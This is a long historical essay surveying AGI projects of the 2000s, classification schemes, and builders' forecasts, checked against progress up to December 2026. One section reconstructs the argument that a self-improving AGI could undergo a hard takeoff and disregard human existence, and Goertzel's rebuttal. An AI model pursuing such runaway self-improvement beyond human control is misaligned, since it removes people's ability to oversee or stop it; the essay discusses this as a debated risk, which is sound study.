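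Connell and Livingston wanted their categories to show whether an objection applies to one project or to a whole approach. For example, Yann LeCun's complaint that HTM had produced no competitive results was about Numenta's method, while the doubt about whether columns in the neocortex have any function applies to anyone who builds an algorithm around them.

Vernon, Metta and Sandini, who came from robotics, divided systems into three groups in *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2007). "Cognitivist" systems manipulate symbols. In "emergent" systems, such as neural networks, thinking arises from many simple interactions or from contact with the world. Hybrid systems combine the two. Goertzel (2014) used much the same division but added "universalist" designs, a category that fits AIXI.

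Two surveys in 2010 covered brain-inspired projects. One of them, *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I* (de Garis, Chen and colleagues, 2010), dealt with large-scale simulations. According to Scientific American's *artificial brains are imminent not*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski chose Blue Brain and Dharmendra Modha's "cat brain" to represent the state of the art in such work. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, had called Modha's claim a hoax.

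*A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* (2010), by Goertzel, Lian and colleagues, reviewed cognitive architectures and sorted them into mainly symbolic systems such as ACT-R, emergentist systems, robots that develop like children, and hybrids such as LIDA and OpenCog. It concluded that nobody could yet tell whether copying the brain's architecture would be enough to reproduce its functions even roughly, and that nobody could yet connect these architectures thoroughly with large brain simulations, which were also called "brain-inspired".

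The shared vocabulary can be misleading. The 2010 survey classifies LIDA as a hybrid because it mixes symbolic and emergent methods, while Wang's grid classifies it as integrated because its builders designed the whole before the parts. ACT-R's builders also call their system a hybrid, but they mean that its rules are symbolic and equations determine which ones it uses.

### Four builders answer the same questions

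After the 2006 workshop in Bethesda, some of the builders tried to compare their designs more directly. Stan Franklin had suggested that LIDA could serve as a common framework for discussing AGI designs. Goertzel wrote a list of questions based mainly on that framework, and four people answered them: Franklin for LIDA, Goertzel for Novamente, Wang for NARS and Alexei Samsonovich for a design that Waser calls Cognitive Constructor.

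Waser thought this exercise showed that the designs were converging on a similar architecture of mind, but one of the two important differences he identified was the form in which each system's parts share information. NARS uses statements in its formal language, Narsese, while Novamente uses its network of nodes and links.

Waser considered the other difference, in attention, more important. LIDA's coalitions compete until one of them takes over the broadcast, while other systems attach priorities to items and may work on many at once. Waser feared that a system without a narrow bottleneck would be too unlike the human mind for anyone to predict how it would turn out. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a bottleneck, since the human one may just reflect the limits of human brains.

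A questionnaire based on LIDA suits systems that resemble LIDA. Its questions cover perception, memory and attention, which AIXI does not have as separate parts. Agreement among four people who could all answer the questions is therefore weak evidence that the whole field was converging. The exercise also compared descriptions of the systems without testing them on a common task.

### The main projects side by side

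The table shows roughly where the projects stood in the later 2000s. The last column gives the standard each project's builders used or implied.

| Project | Goal | Source of knowledge | Learning | Body | Funding | Openness | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Common sense, then learning by reading | Staff writing logic | Very limited | None | Government and business contracts | Partial free versions | Being able to learn from text |
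| Soar | General agents | Hand-written rules | New rules from solved problems | Simulated vehicles, robots | Research grants, military contracts | Public software | Range of tasks |
| ACT-R | A model of human thought | Facts and rules for each task | Practice | Simulated eyes and hands | Research grants | Public software | Match with human data |
| LIDA | A general model of the mind | Built-in skills and experience | From each broadcast | Intended | University; Navy for its predecessor | Published design | Fit with psychology |
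| NARS | Adaptation with limited knowledge and time | Typed statements and experience | With every inference | Optional | Mainly university | Published logic | Improvement with experience |
| Adaptive A.I. | Learning anything, starting at animal level | Simulated senses | Continuous | Simple, virtual | Private | Key methods secret | Three different tasks with one engine |
| Novamente | A human-level mind or better | Teachers and typed facts | Several algorithms | Virtual infant or animal | Consulting | Closed until 2008 | Stages of child development |
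| Numenta | The neocortex's method in software | Streams of data | Patterns and sequences | None | Private investors | Free research version | Recognition and prediction |
| Blue Brain | Accurate brain tissue | Laboratory measurements | None in the 2015 model | None | Mostly Swiss government | Methods published, code later | Match with recordings |
| AIXI | A definition of the ideal agent | Its own experience | Weighing all possible programs | None specified | Academic | Fully published | Reward across all computable worlds |

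The debates were hard to settle because the projects had different criteria for success, as the last column shows. A good result for ACT-R is a close match with human response times, a measure that doesn't apply to AIXI, and Blue Brain could match every recording without solving any problems. Waser complained that some researchers also switched between definitions of intelligence, and so judged their own work by inconsistent standards.

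None of these projects got its knowledge mainly by learning from large amounts of ordinary text. Webmind had tried this and given up, and Lenat thought it could work only after people had entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

### Lenat's criticism of his rivals

In a 2006 talk, Lenat said that other AGI projects started with too little knowledge, overstated the importance of having a body and relied too much on analogies with the brain.

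The first criticism fits Adaptive A.I., Cog and Novamente's virtual infant, all of which were supposed to learn most of what they knew. Waser describes a similar debate within the AGI community about how much to build into a "seed" that would grow into a mind. Daniel Oblinger hoped a very simple agent could learn almost everything with the help of its body and its teachers. Waser suspected much more would have to be built in, because twins raised apart are remarkably alike, which suggests that genes specify many details of the mind. But he mainly wanted to build in drives and a moral sense, whereas Lenat wanted to build in facts.

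Language models are also evidence against Lenat's view, since they start with random weights and no facts, less than any of the systems he criticised. But they have to be trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a few teachers playing fetch with a virtual infant would probably have supplied knowledge too slowly.

He was closer to the truth about bodies, at least for language. Cog's builders regarded a body as one of four sources of human intelligence, along with gradual development, social contact and combining several senses. Connell and Livingston argue more specifically that evolution has shaped the body to solve problems that would otherwise take an enormous amount of computation. That may well hold for catching a ball or walking on rough ground, but less so for language, which language models can handle without a body.

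Analogies to the brain have had mixed results. Language models are neural networks, which descend distantly from a simple model of nerve cells, and this loose analogy proved very useful, more so than Lenat allowed. Projects that followed the brain more closely produced much less general ability.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky also wrote. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, Lenat's earlier program, but thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone so impressed by Eurisko should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that architecture (a system's general design) is overrated and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

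Hanson accepted that critics might be right about particular choices, such as Cyc's use of logic or its secrecy. But he thought no other collection of knowledge came close to Cyc's in size, scope and integration. He argued that if knowledge was as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's, even if they had to translate it into another form.

Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had hardly any knowledge to import. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would still play chess. He thought Cyc might still count and check simple sets of axioms, but it would know nothing about the real world. It also lacked most of what a mind needs, including senses, action and a way to reason with probabilities. Hanson objected that the test was unfair to any system meant for conversation, since people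 couldn't converse either if someone replaced all their words.

For example, if Cyc contains the rule that every dog is a mammal and the fact that Rex is a dog, the renaming turns these into the rule that every G12 is a G40 and the fact that G7 is a G12. Cyc can still conclude that G7 is a G40, but nothing in these two statements connects G12 with dogs. An English-speaking reader made that connection by recognising the word "dog" in the original statements.

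Language models complicate Yudkowsky's argument because they receive text as arbitrary numbers. If someone consistently renamed every word before training, the model would learn just as well and would answer in the renamed language. Its symbols get whatever meaning they have from an immense number of relations to other symbols. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues matched words with their translations by comparing patterns of use in two languages, without a dictionary or any translated text. If a system has enough relations, a symbol can therefore be largely identified without its name. Cyc had millions of assertions, but far fewer such relations than a language model learns from.

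Hanson was right that a system needs a vast amount of knowledge. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that language models predicted text better as they got more data, more computing power and larger networks, while the exact shape of the network made little difference. But architecture still mattered, because the transformer, the network design behind these models, made training on so much text far more practical after it appeared in 2017. Hanson had also expected serious projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the builders of the leading models did not have to.

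Yudkowsky was right to doubt that people could give a machine understanding by typing in statements. He also thought that progress towards general intelligence would depend on deep insight into how minds work. Language models count against that view, because they became highly capable while their builders understood little about how they reached their answers.

### What the surveys left out

Deep learning and statistical language models were almost absent from these surveys, although researchers were already working on both. Deep networks, which have many layers, had been very hard to train. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues revived interest in them by showing that they learned much better if the layers were first trained one at a time.

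The two main ingredients of a modern language model, a neural network and a very large amount of text, also existed, but separately. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a neural network that predicted the next word and learned which words were similar, so that a sentence about a cat could help it with one about a dog. One of their training sets had about 14 million words. In June 2007, the month of Wang's talk, a team at Google presented a language model for translation built from as many as two trillion words. It counted short phrases and had no neural network, so it could not generalise between similar words in the same way.

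The surveys left this work out for understandable reasons. Most of the chapters in Pennachin and Goertzel's book were written in 2002 and 2003. Wang included only projects clearly aimed at AGI, and the researchers behind the omitted work published results on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits or translating Arabic. But a survey that selects projects by their stated aim will miss a general method whose developers have a different aim.

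Pennachin and Goertzel mentioned Paul Werbos's work on recurrent networks, a type of neural network that later became important in language modelling. They acknowledged that AGI might come from "methods totally unrelated to those described here", and expected a different set of categories to seem more natural in ten years. The 2010 survey of architectures gave DeSTIN, an early deep-learning system, as an example of an emergentist design.

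Connell and Livingston came close to describing the approach that later succeeded. They wrote that emergence had become popular because of fast processors, large memories and the amount of machine-readable material online. They warned that nobody could tell in advance how much more of an ingredient a system would need, or whether its performance would level off too soon. OpenAI's 2020 measurements partly resolved this for language models by showing steady gains over a wide range of sizes. In 2007, though, Connell and Livingston classified neural networks under emulation, and their examples of emergence were logical axioms, common-sense facts, learning from reward, evolution and robots such as Cog.

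### Surveyors with projects of their own

Goertzel and Pennachin, the chief architects of Novamente, wrote that an integrative approach like theirs had "an excellent chance" of reaching AGI. They also warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy", and that many contributors to their book must be wrong about important points, since they contradicted one another. They still judged other projects by Novamente's standards. They called Soar a disembodied problem-solving tool and blamed the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project on the lack of a theory of mind. They thought other researchers had wrongly concluded from that failure that integration was a bad idea.

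Wang, who built NARS, is the main advocate of the unified path, and most of the entries in his grid fall under it. Vernon, Metta and Sandini worked on the childlike robot iCub, and their survey emphasizes how mental abilities develop. Itamar Arel, who created DeSTIN, co-wrote the 2010 survey that includes it. That survey focused mainly on the hybrid group, which included Goertzel's OpenCog.

De Garis was building an artificial brain himself while he surveyed other artificial brain projects. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes a four-year project with a budget of 10.5 million yuan. Like CAM-Brain, it was to evolve neural networks quickly in special hardware and connect them according to human designs. The finished brain would contain 10,000 to 50,000 of these networks and control hundreds of a robot's behaviours. Goertzel also co-authored this paper.

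Few people other than the builders of these systems were interested enough to write surveys of them. The builders knew technical details that an outsider could miss, so their descriptions of how the systems work are more useful than their opinions about which would succeed.

### The counts of 2017 and 2020

Later surveys came from people who studied the risks of AGI and weren't building it. Seth Baum's 2017 survey found 45 projects, and a 2020 survey by his organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, found 72. The increase may partly reflect a more thorough search as well as growth in the number of projects.

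These surveys classified the projects by who ran them, where they were based and what they were for. In 2020 almost half were based in the United States and five in China, and six of the 20 multinational projects operated in both countries. More than half stated humanitarian goals, and intellectual goals were the next most common. Many planned to sell AGI as a product, but few explicitly listed profit as a goal. The 2020 survey found no major military project of strategic importance. Most projects did no active work on AGI safety, and some teams openly dismissed concerns about it.

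Most of the projects were small or medium-sized. Blue Brain and DeepMind were among the four largest, but whether their work counts as AGI depends heavily on the criteria. Wang has never listed Blue Brain, and excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo because it wasn't clearly oriented to AGI.

Wang's 2026 list has 13 entries, the same number as in 2007. It omits Cog and OSCAR because they are no longer active, and it also omits CAM-Brain and Polyscheme. OpenCog replaces its predecessor, Novamente. The new entries are AERA, Sigma, ChatGPT and MicroPsi, an architecture that combines thinking with emotion and motivation.

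Wang uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models, because he considers them similar enough at this level of description. He places it under behaviour and classes it as unified, since it extends a single technique. The unified path, which Wang has long recommended, has therefore had its greatest success in a system that copies behaviour, which is not what he thinks intelligence is. He complains that many people now treat AGI and language models as the same thing and don't know about the alternatives. His list corrects that impression, but because it gives every approach one entry, it doesn't show how far ahead language models are in what they can do.

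## What chances the projects were given, and what happened

The builders who surveyed the field also predicted when it would succeed, and most of their early dates have passed. Some predicted that their own system would reach general intelligence, while others predicted only that some system would. Many made their forecasts conditional, usually on funding.

### The builders' dates

In a talk published in early 2006, Voss said that AGI would arrive in less than ten years and that Adaptive A.I. expected to build it in three to six, that is, between 2009 and 2012. He attached no conditions to this forecast because he thought that "the pieces of the puzzle are out there now". By about 2009, his estimate was eight years.

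Goertzel made more forecasts than anyone else and was more careful to state their conditions. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people start to transform the world. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that when he spoke three years later at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference, seven of the ten years were left, and that the original forecast had applied only "if we really tried".

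In another talk from about the same time, Goertzel (2007) estimated how long three routes to artificial general intelligence would take. Copying the brain would take until around 2040, because nobody understood its higher functions. The computer science route could succeed by 2020, a number he described as "not quite out of a hat", if somebody made a concerted effort to fund it. Novamente might need only five years, "if we got enough funding and everything went right". It had been a spare-time project since 2001, and he thought the team had built perhaps 40% of the design. Three people had just begun to work on it full time.

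In about 2008, Ben Goertzel thought it reasonably likely that OpenCog Prime, the AGI design within OpenCog, could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years with adequate funding. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design worked, and that with care and luck $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" in three years. He said he would consider the work about as worthwhile even if his estimate was off by a factor of five. That would extend the estimate to 15 to 50 years, so a failure to reach human-level AGI before about 2023 would not have contradicted his view that the work was worthwhile.

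His later forecasts were similar. World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) includes his view that human-level AI was less than ten years away. Koetsier interviewed him shortly before a conference in Panama City in early 2024, and his forecast became the article's title, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. His predicted window had moved from 2011–2018 to 2027–2032, a shift of almost as many years as had passed between the two forecasts.

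Other builders had similar hopes. Markram said in 2009 that an artificial human brain was ten years away. At that year's Singularity Summit, Itamar Arel, the creator of DeSTIN, argued that AGI might be about ten years off, and Discover reported that most of the audience disagreed. Lenat expected to see real AI in his lifetime. He died in August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In his last year he still argued that such systems could not be trusted.

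### The panel of 2006

The Bethesda workshop ended with a discussion of what was holding AGI back and how soon it would come. Franklin, de Garis and colleagues (2006) published it as *Panel Discussion*. The other six speakers were Sam Adams, Eric Baum, Wang, Steve Grand, Goertzel and Phil Goetz.

*How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?* is a blogger's summary of a recording in which some speakers expected AGI within a decade and others towards the end of the century. They cited a lack of money and researchers, clumsy programming languages and no shared vocabulary as obstacles. They said that work on toy problems did not convince investors, and that a system whose intelligence emerges from the whole is hard to test in stages. They also admitted that they did not really know what they were trying to build.

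The blogger's list omits computing power and training data, both of which turned out to matter a great deal. When someone asked whether AGI had become a science, only one panellist answered, and said that it had always been engineering. Engineers can schedule a bridge's construction because they know that bridges of that type stand up, but nobody knew whether any AGI design would work. Goertzel remarked in his talk that even Microsoft could not predict how long the next version of Windows would take.

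Goertzel's preface to the workshop's proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, is more cautious than his talks. In it he calls the nearness of AGI "difficult to objectively predict", though he expects dramatic progress in the field within two or three years. His best forecast was more modest. He expected research on general intelligence to revive within 5 to 15 years, and thought one exciting announcement would be enough to set it off. Research did revive in that period, but the exciting announcements came mostly from deep learning, which his surveys had barely covered.

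### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people who attended the AGI community's second conference, held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

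The questionnaire listed four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans. For each, respondents gave a best-guess date and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that a machine would reach it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for the Turing test. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* covers a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked several groups, including people at the 2012 AGI conference, about human-level AI.

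| Group and target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI conference 2012, human-level AI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association 2013, human-level AI | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most. Their midpoint estimate differed from the Greek researchers' by only ten years, but few of the Greek researchers replied, and those who did may have been more interested in AGI than the rest.

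Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) reported that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and that a fair number answered "never" to some questions, especially about superhuman AI. Respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes as human has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought a machine might pass the third-grade exam first, through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

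The researchers then asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typing error, some people read $1 billion. The dates moved by only a few years. Several respondents thought so much money would slow the work down, because scholars would turn to administration or a rich field would suppress dissent. Others said that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, and recalled the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports particular scepticism about concentrating money on a few approaches.

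Goertzel and colleagues suggest that these answers were sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from more funding. That may well be true, but the answers look mistaken. Companies now spend well over $100 billion a year on AI, most of it on very large neural networks, which have gone further than any other approach. The respondents were right that this approach also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, which came from a small team at Google. Most respondents expected human-level AI to come from an integrative design, and probability theory was the single technique with the most support.

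An earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, had very different results. It asked academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless write that their results broadly agree with this poll, and that the belief that human-level AI is "just around the corner" is no longer fringe. That is hard to accept when 82% of the academics chose one of those two answers. The 2006 question set a more demanding standard than the Turing test, but the two groups still differed in outlook.

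### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg had predicted for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a blog post from the December before he co-founded DeepMind, he gave a probability distribution with 2025 as the most likely year. The average was 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he left the forecast unchanged, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

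He began with computing power. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

Legg looked to the brain for methods. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain learns from reward by temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists also used. The learner predicts how much reward is coming, compares this with what happens next, and corrects the prediction. Legg took this evidence as a strong hint that the method belonged in an AGI. The neocortex was a harder problem, and he did not expect neuroscientists to explain it in time to help. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years, using layered networks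 that learn how the world changes over time.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, objected in the comments that people with similar knowledge disagreed widely about the date, and that if Legg was 90% sure of an 18-year window, he needed to explain why the others were wrong. Shulman cited Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert on both AI and the brain, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave estimates like his, though he conceded that this sample might be biased. He discounted Tenenbaum's view because it came from cognitive science, which seemed to him "shaky and speculative".

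Shulman made the stronger argument in this exchange, because a forecaster who counts as experts only people who study the same combination of subjects will usually find that they agree.

### Would the designs be dangerous if they worked?

Some people judged the projects by what would happen if one succeeded. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, was the most pessimistic. It doubted that designs like Goertzel's would work, and thought that if one did, the result would probably be a disaster.

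Yudkowsky doubted that the projects would succeed. In about 2008 he complained that most people who attempted AGI thought about which techniques were hard or easy to apply, when the real difficulty was a set of unsolved scientific mysteries. A critic of OpenCog argued that the project could succeed only if an AGI program was simple enough to write with existing software technology and the people running the project had the right idea of how to write it. The critic thought each condition improbable and the two together vanishingly unlikely.

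The argument about danger was separate. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, could not find it set out clearly anywhere, so he reconstructed it from conversations and the institute's writings:

1. Of all possible minds, very few would be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
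3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it, a process known as a hard takeoff.
4. Unless somebody has proved the design safe beforehand, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. He thought the great changes in human values through history suggested that those values were robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGI systems.

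He also doubted anybody could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists might revise, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He thought any efficient general intelligence would be partly unpredictable. His own provably safe design, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed first making simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying how they behaved. People could then use the results to decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

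Goertzel's reply shows that the institute had not established that disaster was likely, but that doesn't make it safe to continue. Someone who gives each of the last three premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, still gets a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. His case for going ahead therefore rests on the benefits, such as cures for diseases and protection from other technologies, and on his belief that nobody could stop the research.

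The dispute was awkward because the institute, along with Novamente, had provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008. Goertzel also held the title of director of research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after the institute changed leaders. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were telling Goertzel on his blog that they hoped his project would fail.

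Voss thought an AGI would go from human to far greater ability in months, faster than the law or society could adapt, but that it would have no agenda of its own unless somebody designed one. The 21 AGI-09 respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put it above 60% in all three cases, and the others differed widely.

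Legg took the danger seriously too. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg ended a talk in London that October with a slide called "the Halloween Scenario". But he disagreed with the institute about what to do. He described its strategy as betting on one horse, a provably correct system designed under central control, and thought it almost certain to fail. He wanted the institute to act more like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety and apply them once one team was clearly making progress.

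Several teams have since competed to develop AI, as Legg wanted, but no parent organisation has been able to direct them all. Goertzel was right that developers would learn about safety mainly by studying systems as they built them. Nobody has proved an advanced system safe, and the methods for controlling such systems remain imperfect. The institute was right that designs like OpenCog would not soon produce a general intelligence, but its claim that they would be deadly if they did remains untested.

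### The forecasts in December 2026

AI has made much progress toward the milestones in the 2009 survey. Language models can do a third-grader's schoolwork. In a 2025 Turing test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang. Judges who talked with it and a real person for five minutes picked it as the human 73% of the time. This fits one respondent's expectation that a successful machine would hide its abilities, but the 2009 researchers had encouraged people to imagine a one-hour test.

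Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a narrow AI system designed to predict the shapes of proteins. Understanding AI later reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had used a more general model, the company's Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in November 2026. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

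People still disagree about whether AI has reached human level in every area. Current models are weaker at learning continually and at very long tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles that humans can solve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one.

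Legg does not think the threshold has been crossed either. He defines "Minimal AGI" roughly as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In late November 2026, he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

The table separates forecasts about a particular project from forecasts about the field.

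| Forecast | Condition | Did that project succeed? | Did human-level AI arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, 2006: his company by 2012, anyone by 2016 | None | No | No |
| Goertzel, 2006: positive singularity by 2016 | A real effort | None named | No |
| Goertzel, 2007: Novamente in about 2011, computer science by 2020 | Funding; for Novamente, also that everything went right | No | No |
| Goertzel, about 2008: OpenCog Prime between 2011 and 2018 | Adequate funding | No | No |
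| Markram, 2009: artificial human brain by 2019 | None | No | No, though his forecast was about a brain |
| Arel, 2009: AGI in about 2019 | None | None named | No |
| Lenat: real AI in his lifetime (to 2023) | None | No | No, by the usual standard |
| Legg, 2009: most likely 2025, 90% range 2018–2036 | No catastrophe | None named | Not by 2025; range still open |
| AGI-09 median: even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040 | No extra funding | None named | Short test passed in 2025 |

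Every forecast that named a project failed. The general forecasts for 2020 or earlier also failed, but by a smaller margin than seemed likely at the time. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, Goertzel's date of 2020 will have been seven years early. The AGI-09 respondents gave even odds that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040, which already looks too cautious.

### Can anyone test a forecast that depends on funding?

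Goertzel could fairly object to some of these verdicts. He forecast what would happen if Novamente or OpenCog had enough money, and he does not think they ever did. If he is right, nobody has shown that those forecasts were false.

Yudkowsky made a similar forecast in 1996, when he wrote that it ought to be possible to reach the singularity by 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance of doing it with $100 million a year. Nobody gave him the money, so the claim was never tested. By 2008 he had rejected it so completely that he had forgotten making it. He now wanted about $10 million a year for researchers and outside projects, and said that with luck they would be ready to start writing code in less than a decade.

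Goertzel's conditional forecast for OpenCog Prime can be tested because he named the amount of funding beforehand. Three years at his lower figure would have cost $4.5 million. In December 2017 SingularityNET raised about $36 million, eight times as much, by selling tokens. It is unclear how much of this reached the AGI work, but an eighth would have met his condition, and three years later the project had nothing close to human-level AGI. Goertzel did say that the lower figure would require care and luck. The upper end of his range was ten years, which, counted from the token sale, runs to the end of 2027.

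If Novamente's team built 40% of the design between 2001 and 2006, mostly in their spare time, the same pace would have completed it in about 2014. More money could have sped up the work, but a lack of money doesn't explain why there was still no complete system years after that date. The 40% was only a guess, and the last parts of a design may be the hardest, but these are also reasons to doubt a five-year forecast based on it.

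Goertzel's other condition, that everything went right, is much worse than the one about money, because any failure would show that something had gone wrong, and so no result could count against the forecast. In Goertzel (2010), *what would it take to move rapidly*, he described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress and said his answer had hardly changed in five years. An investor would have wanted to know what the team had learned in that time that made success more likely.

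Respondents to the AGI-09 survey thought that even $100 billion a year would change their predicted dates by only a few years. If they were right, lack of money is a poor explanation for missing a date by a decade. Later spending suggests that they were wrong, but it went mainly to an approach that Goertzel considered too simple to reach human-level AGI, so more money for the field would not necessarily have helped his design.

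### What a nearly correct date shows

Legg's date may turn out to be nearly right, but so many people made forecasts that one was bound to be. Tim Tyler, who commented on Legg's post, had given the same date in an estimate published a year earlier. Goertzel's forecast of 2020 was also much closer than those of most academics at the 2006 anniversary conference, but his method contributed almost nothing to the systems that now come nearest to general intelligence.

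Legg's reasons are better evidence of insight than his date, because people can check them separately. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, two years later than he expected. In 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022. It was a single network that captioned pictures, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it had no hearing and was weak at new tasks. Both predictions were a few years early, but much more accurate than guesses would have been.

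He was also partly right about the algorithms. Today's leading systems combine networks that learn to predict sequences with training by reward, which is close to the combination he described. But they do not use the candidates he listed for the predictive networks, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. They use the transformer, which came from work on translation and owed little to the neuroscience he was studying. He had identified the right family of methods, which the AGI-09 respondents as a group had not, but he could not have built such a system from what he knew in 2009.

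Legg's present estimate is much more confident than his forecast of 17 years ago, although the two look alike. In 2011 he described his distribution as log-normal, a curve with a long tail towards later dates. With its peak in 2025 and its average in 2028, the curve has its even-odds point in about 2027. Under that curve, if AGI had not arrived by late November 2026, it would have only about a 15% chance of arriving before 2028. Legg now puts that chance at 65%. "Minimal AGI" may be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009, but most of the increase probably comes from seeing what current models can do.
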